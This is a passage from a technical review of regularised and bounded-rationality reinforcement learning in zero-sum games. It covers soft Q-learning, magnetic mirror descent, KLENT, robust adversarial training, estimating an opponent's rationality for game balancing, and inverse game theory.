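The experiments used five zero-sum games. Three were pursuit games on 4×4, 6×6 and 8×8 grids with obstacles, in which an evader tries to reach an exit cell before a pursuer lands on the evader's cell. On the smallest and largest grids, a move succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise takes the agent to the cell to the left of the intended one. The fourth game was Littman's soccer. In the fifth, two agents play rock, paper, scissors until one wins four times in a row.

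Guan and colleagues count a state as solved only if three values are close to its exact Nash value: the value the algorithm learned, the value when the player's policy faces a best-responding opponent, and the value when the opponent's policy faces a best-responding player. This is much harder to achieve than a good win rate, which Littman's Q-learning agents had even though they were exploitable. The test measures closeness relative to the Nash value, so it needs some adjustment where that value is zero, as at the start of rock, paper, scissors.

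Over ten runs, Soft Nash Q²-learning solved slightly more states than minimax-Q in most of the games and took much less computing time. Part of the gap in computing time may come from the implementation, because minimax-Q had to call a general-purpose Python solver at every update, and such solvers have a large overhead on small matrices.

Starting from a learned reference policy saved further time. Guan and colleagues first trained the agents on the same grid with a 75% chance of a successful move, then averaged the resulting policies with uniform ones to form the reference. Compared with a uniform reference, this cut the time to solve 90% of the states on the 4×4 grid from 1,200 seconds to 600, and the time to solve 80% on the 8×8 grid from 7,200 seconds to 3,600. It did not speed up full convergence. These figures compare two versions of the same algorithm and appear to leave out the earlier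 training, so they matter most to someone who already has a policy from a simulator or a similar task.

### Why fixed-β soft Q-learning failed

The method of Grau-Moya and colleagues, with β and the references fixed, failed to reach Nash play in all five games, although Guan and colleagues tuned it for its best performance. Guan and colleagues attribute the failure to the fixed regularisation. The choice of reference and the nested formula could also be responsible, and the experiments did not separate these three possible causes.

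In rock, paper, scissors, the reference policy is the most likely cause. Each row of a stage game contains one win, one draw and one loss, so with a uniform reference the nested formula gives all three actions the same value. It therefore returns the uniform policy, which is the Nash policy, at any β. But Guan and colleagues used a randomly generated default reference, because a uniform one would already have been the solution. If fixed-β soft Q-learning had the same default, it could not have learned the Nash policy. When both agents play uniformly, every action earns the same, and a Boltzmann policy over equal payoffs equals the reference, which in this case is not uniform.

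The nested formula would have been a problem even with a uniform reference, because the test also checks the learned value. For a single round with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, the formula gives −0.78 at β = 5, but the correct value is 0 in both the Nash equilibrium and the regularised one.

The two-by-two example from earlier sections offers some guidance on the grid games. At β = 5, the regularised equilibrium's value for the starting position is within 2% of the Nash value, while the nested formula's value is 63% too low. Tuning β would not have fixed the method, because the policies stay near their references at a low β and the formula tends to the wrong limit at a high β. The failures are therefore weak evidence against fixed regularisation itself. A run with the exact regularised equilibrium, at the same β and with the same references, would show how much of the error is due to limited rationality.

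### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed reference and a moving one at the same time. In magnetic mirror descent, each agent chooses its next policy to maximise

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,q_t(a)-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t),$$

where q_t(a) is the average payoff of action a against the other agent's current policy. The first KL term is the familiar penalty for leaving the reference ρ, which they call the magnet. The second limits how far the policy moves from its previous version π_t, and it vanishes once the policy stops changing. The solution is

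$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\Big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\eta/\beta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\Big]^{\frac{1}{1+\eta/\beta}}.$$

If the policies converge, they reach the regularised equilibrium for β and ρ, which the magnet alone determines. The step size η affects only whether they converge and how fast.

In a matrix game this is the penalised multiplicative weights update from the previous section with a different learning rate. The new guarantee is that if η is at most 1/(βL²), where L is the largest payoff in absolute value, D shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + η/β at every step, from any starting policies that give every action some probability. In the running example with β = 1, this guarantees a thousandfold reduction in 31 steps, the same number as for the predictive update. With β = 10, it guarantees the same reduction in 2,770 steps, compared with 280 for the predictive update. Each step needs one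 payoff evaluation instead of two, but as β grows, the fewer evaluations per step soon fail to make up for the extra steps. The proof also covers sequential games with hidden information if the agents randomise over plans for the whole game.

Sokota and colleagues tried two modifications to get from the regularised equilibrium to Nash play. One raises β while shrinking the step size, and the other keeps β constant and lets the magnet trail behind the current policy. They tested both on four small games, including Leduc poker, which has six cards and 9,300 decision points, and the last policies approached Nash play in every case. Both versions did about as well as or better than counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for solving poker-like games, but an improved form of that method, CFR+, did best. In Leduc poker, magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of 0.08 in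 under 1,000 iterations, whereas an earlier regularised method had needed 200,000.

Holeček and Lisý know of no proof that magnetic mirror descent converges when either the magnet or the temperature changes. The argument above for moving references suggests that a changing magnet should work in matrix games if the agents nearly solve each regularised game before the magnet changes, but a continuously trailing magnet changes whether or not they have done so.

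Sokota and colleagues also trained neural networks by self-play on two larger games with hidden moves, a 3×3 version of the board game Hex and a form of noughts and crosses. They added the two penalties to PPO, a widely used policy-learning algorithm. To estimate exploitability, they trained a separate network for 10 million steps to beat each finished policy. Magnetic mirror descent had clearly lower estimated exploitability than both unmodified PPO and an established self-play method, and it beat both in direct matches. They tuned its temperature and step size but left the other methods at their default settings, which probably exaggerates the difference. The estimates are lower bounds, because a better-trained opponent might have exploited the policies more.

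### KLENT

Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, apply almost the same update to full-sized board games. Their method, KLENT, rewards entropy with weight τ and penalises divergence from the previous policy with weight κ:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\exp\Big(\frac{Q(a)+\kappa\log\pi_t(a)}{\tau+\kappa}\Big).$$

This is magnetic mirror descent with a uniform magnet, β = 1/τ and η = 1/κ. Ota and colleagues do not present the ingredients as new. For matrix games they prove that the policies converge if

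$$\tau(\tau+2\kappa)>\frac{\|R\|^2}{4},$$

where ‖R‖ is the spectral norm of the payoff matrix, the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. In the running example this norm is 2.618. With τ = 1, κ therefore has to exceed 0.36, whereas the earlier theorem requires at least 4. The two results are not equivalent, however. The new one is local, so it applies only to policies that start close enough to the equilibrium. In matching pennies, where the condition becomes τ(τ + 2κ) > 1, simulations agreed closely with it. With κ = 1, the policies converged at τ = 0.5 and oscillated at τ = 0.3.

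A second theorem shows that in turn-based games of limited length, the policy converges to one proportional to exp(Q/τ), first in positions near the end of the game and then further back. This is still a soft policy, not Nash play. Ota and colleagues use τ = 0.03, which corresponds to a β of about 33 when a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If one of two moves is better by 0.1, the policy is about 28 times as likely to choose it. In their main evaluation, the agent always plays its most probable move.

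They tested KLENT on Animal Shogi, 5×5 chess, 9×9 Go, Hex and Othello, without the look-ahead search that AlphaZero uses in training. KLENT reached an average win rate of 50% against fixed, pretrained opponents after 75 million simulator evaluations. Gumbel AlphaZero, a more economical version of AlphaZero and the strongest rival, needed 300 million. After 800 million evaluations, and with search allowed during the matches, the win rates were:

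| Game | AlphaZero | Gumbel AlphaZero | KLENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Shogi | 31% | 67% | 63% |
| 5×5 chess | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| 9×9 Go | 7% | 37% | 89% |
| Hex | 8% | 47% | 98% |
| Othello | 51% | 47% | 55% |

The advantage is largest in Go and Hex, which have the most legal moves per turn. Search uses many simulator evaluations to choose each move, so measuring efficiency by the number of evaluations favors a method without search. On a full 19×19 Go board, KLENT learned about as efficiently as AlphaZero. Ota and colleagues caution that their results do not show which method would be stronger with unlimited computing power.

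Removing the entropy penalty worsened results in all five games. In Animal Shogi, the win rate rose to 75% and then declined as the policy became almost deterministic. Ota and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of exploration. The cycling seen in matrix games is probably not the cause, since values in a turn-based game settle from the end of the game backwards. Removing the KL penalty made the policy change more abruptly and lowered performance, by a large margin in 9×9 Go. Averaging short-term and long-term estimates of a move's value also improved performance, so regularisation does not account for the whole gain.

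Ota and colleagues also tested a version with only an entropy bonus, which they counted as part of the return, as soft Q-learning does. In 9×9 Go it won 14% of its games after 800 million evaluations, against 89% for KLENT. A fixed uniform reference with no limit on the size of each update was clearly inadequate for that task. However, all these figures are win rates against particular opponents, so they don't measure how well an opponent dedicated to beating these agents would do.

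### Training against an adversary that becomes more rational

In the methods so far, both agents become more rational together. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) instead gives the opponent its own rationality schedule, with the aim of training simulated robots to cope with disturbances. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a protagonist learns a task such as hopping while an adversary learns to push it off balance. A strong adversary can prevent the protagonist from learning anything, especially when rewards are rare.

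Their method, QARL, starts with an adversary that acts almost at random and gradually lowers its temperature α, which is 1/|β_op| in the notation used here. Both agents learn with soft actor-critic, a standard maximum-entropy method for continuous actions. The temperature is a random draw from a distribution p, and after each round of training the algorithm chooses a new p that solves

$$\min_{p}\ \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{target})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim p}[J(\alpha)]\ge\xi,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{old})\le\epsilon.$$

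The target distribution has a mean of 0.001, which makes the adversary almost fully rational. J is the protagonist's return, so the first constraint lets the adversary improve only while the protagonist stays above a floor ξ. The second prevents sudden jumps in temperature. In the hopping task, the floor was 5. The temperature fell while the protagonist scored above it, and held steady or rose when the score dropped below.

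Reddi and colleagues evaluated the method on 15 simulated control tasks with ten runs each. They measured performance by freezing the trained protagonist and training a new adversary against it, much as Littman did with his challengers. They measured robustness by removing the adversary and varying physical properties such as mass and friction. Scores are reported as changes relative to soft actor-critic trained without an adversary.

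| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with noisy gradient steps | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Adversary's force raised on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Adversary's force raised by QARL's scheduling rule | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Agents trained with an adversary, except for those trained with QARL, did worse against a new adversary than agents trained without one. This supports the view that facing a strong adversary too early disrupts learning. QARL improves performance only slightly, and its main benefit is robustness to changed physical conditions.

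The fourth row is the most informative comparison, because that method uses the same scheduling rule but adjusts the adversary's maximum force instead of its rationality. The difference in results suggests that gradually increasing difficulty does not explain QARL's results on its own, but the change in rationality may not explain them either. A nearly random adversary at full force pushes hard in every direction, whereas a weak adversary barely disturbs the protagonist. QARL's agents therefore met large and varied disturbances from the start, and this alone could prepare them for changes in mass or friction. Training against random full-force pushes throughout would test this explanation, but no method in the table does this.

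In another test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind across part of the route. The RARL agent settled on a poor policy. The QARL agent learned to anchor one leg to the ground while moving the others, and it withstood winds up to four times as strong as those in training.

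## Estimating an opponent's rationality and balancing a game

A designer who trains two programs against each other can choose both inverse temperatures, but a program that plays against a person has to infer the person's inverse temperature from their moves. Grau-Moya and colleagues estimate the opponent's inverse temperature, β_op, by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed moves most probable. The program, which they call the player, then adjusts its own inverse temperature, β_pl, accordingly.

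### Maximum likelihood with one parameter

The program assumes that the opponent follows the published Boltzmann policy over the values Q_op(s,o), the soft average of each column over the player's actions. If the program has seen actions o₁, …, o_m in states s₁, …, s_m, the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(\beta_{op})=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\log\rho_{op}(o_i|s_i)+\beta_{op}\,Q_{op}(s_i,o_i)-\log Z_{op}(s_i)\Big].$$

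With the Q-values held fixed, the derivative of log Z_op is the expected value of Q_op under the model, so

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\beta_{op}}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[Q_{op}(s_i,o_i)-\sum_o\pi_{op}(o|s_i)\,Q_{op}(s_i,o)\Big].$$

Each term is the value of the chosen action minus the expected value under the model. If the opponent keeps choosing actions worth more to the player than this expected value, the estimate rises. The second derivative is minus the sum of the variances of Q_op under the model. It is never positive, so any local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global maximum.

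Suppose an opponent has two actions worth 1 and 0 to the player and takes the first 30 times in 100. At β_op = 0 the model expects 50 such choices, so the gradient is 30 − 50 = −20 and the estimate moves down. It stops where the model also expects 30:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_{op}}}=0.3,\qquad \beta_{op}=\ln\frac{0.3}{0.7}=-0.85.$$

The opponent looks like a weak adversary. The standard error is 0.22, so a 95% interval runs from about −1.27 to −0.42. If the opponent had never taken the first action, the likelihood would keep rising as β_op fell, so the estimate would be minus infinity.

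Strong opponents are harder to measure because they seldom make the mistakes that would reveal how strong they are. The table shows how many choices between payoffs of 1 and 0 are needed to reduce the standard error to 10% of β.

| Magnitude of β_op | Probability of a mistake | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 510 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 22,000 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 120 million |

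Decisions between closer payoffs are more informative about β. For any β, the most informative gap between two payoffs is about 2.4/|β|. At that gap, the opponent errs one time in twelve, and about 230 choices are enough to estimate β.

Grau-Moya and colleagues claim an advantage for the method because learning one number takes far less data than learning the opponent's whole policy. However, the model can represent only opponents on the scale from adversary to partner. They note that against an arbitrary policy, the estimate converges to the value that brings the model closest to that policy. The fit may still be poor. Suppose an opponent always presses the left button, which is worth 1 in half the states and 0 in the others, while the right button is worth the reverse. The average value of its choices is 0.5, so the estimate is β_op = 0. The program then treats a completely predictable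 opponent as equally likely to press either button.

The published policy formula wrongly assumes that the player sees the opponent's action before moving, and this error also affects the estimate. In the running example, with payoffs (2, −1) and (−1, 1) and β_pl = 1, an opponent with β_op = −1 chooses column 1 with probability 0.391 at the regularised equilibrium. Fitting the published formula to those choices gives an estimate of β_op = −0.48, so the opponent appears about half as rational as it is.

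### Learning Q and β_op together

Algorithm 2 of Grau-Moya and colleagues learns the Q-table and the estimate of β_op at the same time. After every move, it makes the usual soft Q-learning update, using the current estimate to compute the next state's value, and then moves the estimate a small step along the gradient. The gradient formula treats Q as fixed, although Q depends on the estimate through the values of later states.

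This can make a wrong estimate self-confirming. Suppose the player makes no decisions, and the opponent can either end the game with a payoff of 0 or enter a room where it will choose between payoffs of 1 and −1. Without discounting, the room's soft value is log cosh(β_op)/β_op, which is 0.66 at β_op = 2 and −0.66 at β_op = −2. A partner with β_op = 2 enters to help the player and an adversary with β_op = −2 enters to harm it, but both enter 79% of the time. An observer who sees only the first choice will find that its initial estimate fits perfectly, whether that estimate is 2 or −2. The first few choices inside the room would reveal the correct sign, but a program that rarely observes such states could keep the wrong one for a long time.

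The dependence is often weaker. In the two-by-two grid game with β_pl = 5, when the opponent follows the published formulas with β_op = −5, a program using Q-values learned for a random opponent estimates β_op as −5.4. The estimate returns to −5 as the Q-values adjust.

### What the regret theorem guarantees

To describe how the estimate improves, Grau-Moya and colleagues divide play into R rounds. Let L_j(β) be the negative log-likelihood of the opponent's moves in round j, and β^(j) the estimate the program used in that round. For a fixed opponent, their Theorem 2 gives

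$$\sum_{j=1}^{R}L_j(\beta^{(j)})-\min_u\sum_{j=1}^{R}L_j(u)=O(\sqrt R).$$

The left-hand side is the regret, the extra loss compared with the best single β in hindsight. The bound on the average regret over R rounds shrinks like 1/√R, so four times as many rounds halve it. The paper gives no proof, but for fixed Q-values this is a standard result about gradient steps on convex losses, provided the estimates and gradients stay bounded.

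Comparing the program's estimates with the best β in hindsight is less informative when Q changes with the estimate, because that β is best only for the losses that arose under the program's own estimates. Using a different β from the start would have changed the Q-values and therefore the losses.

Low regret also does not imply an accurate estimate, although Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that the method "guarantees correct approximation" of a fixed opponent's β_op. If all of the opponent's actions have equal value in the states it visits, every β fits equally well and every estimate has zero regret. If the opponent is highly rational, very different estimates can fit almost equally well. With payoffs of 1 and 0, estimating β_op as −10 when it is actually −20 adds an expected loss of only 0.045 nats over a thousand choices. The predictions in those states are nearly perfect, but a program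 that copies the estimate into its own β_pl will be off by a factor of two, which may matter in states with closer payoffs.

For an opponent that changes, the bound becomes

$$O\Big(\sqrt R\,\Big(1+\sum_{j=1}^{R-1}(u^*_{j+1}-u^*_j)^2\Big)\Big),$$

where u*_j is the value that best fits round j. The regret is now relative to a different best value in each round. Grau-Moya and colleagues interpret the sum as the amount by which the opponent changes. But u*_j comes from a finite sample, so it varies even if the opponent never does. With 100 choices a round in the two-action example, two successive best fits differ by 0.095 on average when squared. After 1,000 rounds the sum is about 95, and the bound on the average regret is growing with √R instead of shrinking. The theorem would be informative only if each round were long enough to make the sampling noise negligible.

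### The grid-world experiments

The first experiments used the 5×6 grid mentioned earlier. Each agent can move left, right, up or down, or try to pick something up. The player receives a reward of −0.02 for any movement and 1 for picking up the object in cell (2, 6). If both agents try to enter the same cell, or one tries to enter a cell the other has just occupied, the blocked agent stays where it is. Because the environment is deterministic, Grau-Moya and colleagues could use a high learning rate of 0.5.

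In the first experiment, the player had β_pl fixed at 20 and trained against nine opponents, with β_op from −20 to 20 in steps of 5. The player earned high rewards with partners and weak adversaries, and low rewards against strong adversaries. With β_pl = 5, the pattern was the same but the rewards were slightly lower. Over a wider range of settings, rewards were highest when both parameters were large and positive, and lowest when both were at the bottom of their ranges. The two parameters therefore control performance, at least for agents that follow the published policies.

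The estimation test used β_pl = 10, with the opponent's moves generated using β_op = 5 in one case and −10 in the other. Without being given β_op, Algorithm 2 converged to the correct value in both cases from three different starting estimates.

This shows that joint learning can work, even though the theory does not guarantee it. But it was the easiest possible test, because the opponent used exactly the policy formula that the program was fitting, with the same rewards and reference policy. The test therefore could not have revealed the bias calculated above for an opponent at the regularised equilibrium.

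### Pong with a neural network

A table of Q-values is impractical when the state consists of continuous positions and speeds. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to play the Roboschool version of Pong, a ball game with two paddles. The network's 13 inputs are the horizontal and vertical positions and velocities of the two paddles and the ball, plus the time. Each agent has nine actions, which combine left, stay or right with up, stay or down. The network has two hidden layers of 100 units and 81 outputs, one for each pair of actions.

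With all 81 Q-values available at once, the program can compute the soft averages and both policies exactly. The number of outputs is the product of the two agents' action counts, so this design suits small action sets like Pong's.

As in deep Q-networks, the program learned from random batches of 32 stored transitions and computed the targets with a separate copy of the network. This copy was updated only every 30,000 steps, so the targets did not shift with every training update. The loss is the squared difference between Q(s,a,o) and R + γV(s′), where V comes from the nested formula. The reward is 1 when the player scores and −1 when the opponent does.

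With β_pl = 20, the player lost on balance to an opponent with β_op = −50 and did well against weak adversaries and partners.

The last experiment tested a rule for balancing the game:

$$\beta_{pl}=|\beta_{op}|+\Delta.$$

The program puts its current estimate of β_op into the rule, and the designer chooses Δ to make the program stronger or weaker than its opponent. Grau-Moya and colleagues pretrained an opponent with β_op = −20 against a clearly stronger player with β_pl = 50. They then let the program estimate β_op and adjust β_pl during play. When β_pl was close to |β_op|, the average reward was about 0, so the two sides scored about equally often. Changing Δ changed the average reward.

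Grau-Moya and colleagues call the rule a simple heuristic, and it suits Pong because the two sides have the same task. But in the 5×6 grid, a perfect adversary can always keep the player from the object, so equal inverse temperatures need not give equal chances. A designer would have to find a suitable Δ for each such game, and it might vary with skill level.

The rule also creates a feedback loop, because the estimate of β_op depends on β_pl through Q_op. In the running example, suppose a person chooses column 1 with probability 0.285 whatever the program does. The estimate of β_op is −1.00 for β_pl = 1 and −0.92 for β_pl = 5, and it approaches −1.84 as β_pl approaches 0. The model assumes that the person knows how well the program plays and has adapted to it, so a person who has not noticed a change in β_pl will seem to have become more or less rational.

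### Balancing games for people

Every opponent in these experiments was a program, although the stated aim was to suit human players. No one seems to have published a trial of the balancing rule with people since. Later studies have tested other ways of adjusting difficulty with human players, and they give some idea of what such a trial would involve.

*Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment via Fast User Adaptation* (2020), which uses an air hockey game, is the closest in subject. Nine people aged 22 to 29 played against opponents that adjusted after about a minute of observation, and again halfway through a four-minute session. One of the two comparison methods had nine levels of difficulty and moved up a level when the person won and down a level when they lost. This rule needs no model of rationality, so it would be the natural baseline for the 2018 method. In sessions this short, a program may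 also have very little data. A hundred choices gave a standard error of 0.22 in the two-action example above, but only because the person's β was small and the payoffs were known.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes the largest test, which used a chess program called Allie. Allie learned from records of human games to predict people's moves, how long they think and when they resign, and it varies how much it searches during play. Against online players rated from 1000 to 2600 Elo, its strength differed from theirs by 49 points on average, a gap that gives the stronger side an expected score of about 57%. Allie matched people over a wide range of skill without estimating β, but it needed a large archive of human play, which a new video game does not have.

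Another alternative is to imitate the person instead of summarising them in one number. In *Personalized Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* (2024), one program learns to imitate the person while a second learns to beat the imitator, and the game periodically makes the second program the person's opponent. An imitator would reproduce a habit such as always pressing left, which the estimate of β_op does not capture. The same paper cites a study by Hagelback and Johansson in which people said they enjoyed playing more against opponents that adapted to their performance. That supports the premise of game balancing more directly than design experience does.

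A game can adjust its difficulty without an opponent. *Continuous Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in a Visual Working Memory Game* (2023) compares a learned method for doing this with two rule-based methods on 52 people. Scores fell significantly less with the learned method as the game became harder over 20 trials.

*Minibal* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) balances board games without estimating anything about the opponent. The program searches ahead as usual, but chooses the move with the smallest positive value, so that it is barely ahead. If every move has a negative value, it chooses the one closest to zero. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave tested it in seven games, including chess and draughts, with strong evaluation functions on one side and weak ones on the other. An ordinary search with the strong functions won 95% of its games. With 20 seconds a move, the balanced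 version won 21%, drew 54% and lost 24%.

An earlier version, which aimed for a value as close to zero as possible, whether positive or negative, lost 69% of its games. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave suspect that it entered slightly losing positions too often and gave weaker opponents many chances to win from them. Against a very weak opponent, the better version still won too often. All the opponents were again programs. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave call for large trials with people.

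Their method responds to the position on the board, while the 2018 rule responds to the opponent's skill, so the two have different faults. A program that eases off whenever it is ahead can leave a good player feeling that a lead makes no difference. One that matches an estimated β can still win every game if the estimate is wrong.

### Estimating β from human play

Although the balancing rule has not been tested on people, researchers have used the same likelihood to estimate rationality from people's choices. In *The Impact of Humanoid Affect Expression on Human Behavior* (2018), people played a security game against a robot and chose which gate to attack in each round. The defender's strategy stayed constant, so every gate had a known expected payoff and each person's β could be estimated from their choices. This avoids the problem of a Q-table that changes with the estimate. *A Robot's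 Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions* (2019) applies the method to a similar game. It also fits a second model in which people weigh features of the options differently, so unusual priorities are not necessarily treated as irrationality.

With moving vehicles, the other side's strategy cannot be held constant. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a robot car infers β while it interacts with a human driver. The car considers a few possible values of β and two roles for the driver, who either leads or accommodates the car. After each stretch of driving, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every combination of β and role. Because the possible values of β are finite, the estimate cannot grow without bound.

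Tian and colleagues interpret a low β as a sign that the model describes the driver badly, not just that the driver is careless. The car then guards against a wider range of manoeuvres, though in tests on real traffic data it was less cautious than a standard monitor that always prepares for the worst case. The 2018 balancing rule instead makes the program play worse when the estimate is low. Against the person who always presses left, the car's response would be safer.

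*Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (2023) infers both a rationality coefficient and a level of reasoning for each driver. The level of reasoning is how many steps of "what will the other driver expect me to do?" the driver works through. Inferring both helps distinguish a driver who responds consistently to a naive prediction of the other driver from one who responds erratically to a good prediction.

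### Competence and the size of the stakes

All these estimates assume that the observer knows how much the opponent values each action. Boltzmann policies depend only on the product of β and the payoffs, so doubling the payoffs and halving β leaves behaviour unchanged. In the two-action example, an opponent who values the first action at 2 has an estimated β of −0.42 instead of −0.85.

Neither collecting more data from the same kind of choice nor changing the points at stake can resolve this. If a designer doubles the points, the person's response shows how the product changes, but not whether the person cares a lot about points and chooses carelessly or cares little and chooses carefully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same obstacle in learning from people who compare a program's outputs, where estimating their rationality requires a separate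 "calibration" reward that the researchers already know.

The value of β can change greatly with the units of payoff. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) takes a range of 4 to 16 for human β from behavioural studies, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. In its own setting a typical value is half a US cent, so the range becomes 800 to 3,200 per dollar. This conversion assumes that people are as sensitive to half a cent as subjects in the original studies were to the full payoffs. If β instead stayed at 16 per dollar, someone choosing between half a cent and nothing would take the money only 52% of the time.

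The ambiguity is mostly harmless when balancing a single game, because the program needs to predict the person's moves, and those depend only on the product. It matters when someone interprets the estimate as skill or applies it to a game with different stakes. It could also make balancing counterproductive. If a bored person starts playing carelessly, the estimated β falls, so the program plays more weakly and the game becomes even duller.

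### Recovering payoffs from play

Inverse game theory starts with the agents' behaviour and works back to the payoffs. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, study zero-sum games in which both agents play the quantal response equilibrium with the same temperature τ = 1/β. Taking logarithms of the player's Boltzmann policy gives

$$\sum_o\pi_{op}(o)\big[Q(a,o)-Q(1,o)\big]=\tau\log\frac{\pi_{pl}(a)}{\pi_{pl}(1)}$$

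for each action a after the first, and the opponent's policy gives similar equations. With m actions for one agent and n for the other there are m + n − 2 equations, usually far fewer than the mn unknown payoffs. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that the payoffs are weighted sums of d known features, so that only the d weights θ are unknown.

For the running example, suppose the observer knows that

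$$Q=\theta_1\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\theta_2\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The true weights are 2 and 1, and τ is 1. From the equilibrium probabilities, 0.489 for row 1 and 0.391 for column 1, the observer obtains

$$-0.391\,\theta_1+0.827\,\theta_2=0.045\,\tau,\qquad 0.489\,\theta_1-0.534\,\theta_2=0.443\,\tau.$$

The solution is θ₁ = 2τ and θ₂ = τ. The first feature matters twice as much as the second, but the solution does not determine τ. Liao and colleagues complete the calculation by assuming that τ is known. Virk and colleagues estimate τ by assuming that the reward scale is known, which here means knowing the length of the vector θ. The length is √5, which gives τ = 1. An observer who assumed a length of 1 would get τ = 0.447 and the same ratio of weights.

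Both methods require the equations' coefficient matrix to have rank d, so that the equations determine a unique direction for θ. Virk and colleagues also require non-uniform play, since uniform play is consistent with a game that has no stakes. Both methods estimate the probabilities by counting how often each action occurs, and their errors shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observed pairs of actions. The constants are larger if some actions are very rare, because a small error in a small probability has a large effect on its logarithm. The likelihood for β_op has the same difficulty with highly rational agents.

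Virk and colleagues compared the approaches on random games with ten actions each, five features, a true weight vector of length 1, τ = 2 and 10,000 observations. Their method had an average error of 0.124 in the weights. A method that assumed a temperature had an error of 0.140 when it assumed the right one, 0.503 when it assumed τ = 1 and 1.045 when it assumed τ = 4. Scale accounts for nearly all of the two larger errors, because halving a vector of length 1 moves it by 0.5 and doubling it moves it by 1. The experiment confirms that a wrong temperature distorts the payoffs, but Virk and colleagues' method could do without the temperature only because it used the correct length of the weight vector.

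If the rank condition fails, many sets of weights explain the same behaviour. Both papers then compute a region that contains all of them with high probability. In Liao and colleagues' six-feature example game, the estimated payoffs did not approach the true ones as the data grew, but the equilibrium of the estimated game approached the observed policies.

For games with several states, the observer first recovers the Q-values in each state and then subtracts the expected value of the next state to get the rewards. This requires knowing or estimating the transition probabilities, and enough visits to every state. Liao and colleagues can relax the second requirement by assuming that the policies in different states share a formula, which controls the average error instead of the largest. Their simulation with four states, five actions each and six steps had the following errors.

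| Sample size | Error in rewards | Error in policies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

Reproducing a player's behaviour in a game is much easier than inferring their rewards. An error that shrinks as 1/√N would fall by 68% over this range of N. The error in the policies fell by 66%, but the error in the rewards fell by only 41%, with little improvement at the end.

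Virk and colleagues' multi-state version fixes the length of the weights behind the Q-values rather than those behind the rewards. This is harder to justify because the Q-values include the agents' future entropy terms, which depend on the unknown temperature. In their eight-state simulations, the errors still fell at close to the predicted rate, even when the program had to estimate the transitions.

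Neither method fits the 2018 setting exactly, because both give the two agents the same temperature, while the balancing rule is meant for agents whose temperatures differ. A game program already has R, so if the person cares about the score, the program can estimate a separate β_op from the person's choices alone, as in the first example.

The program could also steer the game towards situations where the opponent's choices are more informative. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) study a leader that moves first and tries to learn the costs of a follower, which replies with a Boltzmann policy. The leader chooses the action with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how much the reply should reveal about the unknown costs. A second version weighs this information against the leader's own costs, and in simulations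 it approached the best strategy faster than a leader that did not explore deliberately. Both versions assume that the leader already knows the follower's rationality. Otherwise, no choice of action could separate rationality from the overall scale of the costs, because the follower's replies depend on the two only through their product.

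## How well Boltzmann policies describe human players

A Boltzmann policy is consistent with two accounts of how a person chooses actions. In the first, which Grau-Moya and colleagues assume, the person weighs payoff against the effort of departing from a default. In the second, the person aims for the best action but makes mistakes, and mistakes that lose more payoff are less frequent. Experiments support the pattern both accounts predict, but the same β rarely fits different games.

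### Effort or error

In a one-shot game, the two accounts give the same probabilities, so they cannot be told apart from choices alone. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, describe the error account as adding a random term to each action's payoff. The term may represent a miscalculation or something the person cares about that the experimenter left out. According to Goeree and colleagues, economists more often interpret the term in the second way.

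The two accounts predict different behavior when one choice leads to another. Suppose a person with β = 2 can take a sure 0.8 or enter the room from an earlier example, which offers two actions worth 1 and 0. Someone who only expects to make errors in the room values it at its average payoff, 0.881, and enters 54% of the time. Someone who also counts the effort of choosing values it at its soft value, 0.717, and enters 46% of the time. An experimenter would need about 400 such choices to pick the right account 95% of the time.

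Another test is to split one decision into steps. Suppose options A, B and C are worth 1, 1 and 0. A person can choose among all three at once, or first decide whether to take A and, if not, choose between B and C. With β = 2, the probability of choosing A in each case is as follows.

| Account | All at once | In two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at each decision | 0.468 | 0.559 |
| Information cost, default of 1/3 for each option | 0.468 | 0.468 |
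| Information cost, default of 1/2 for each choice in a step | Not applicable | 0.638 |

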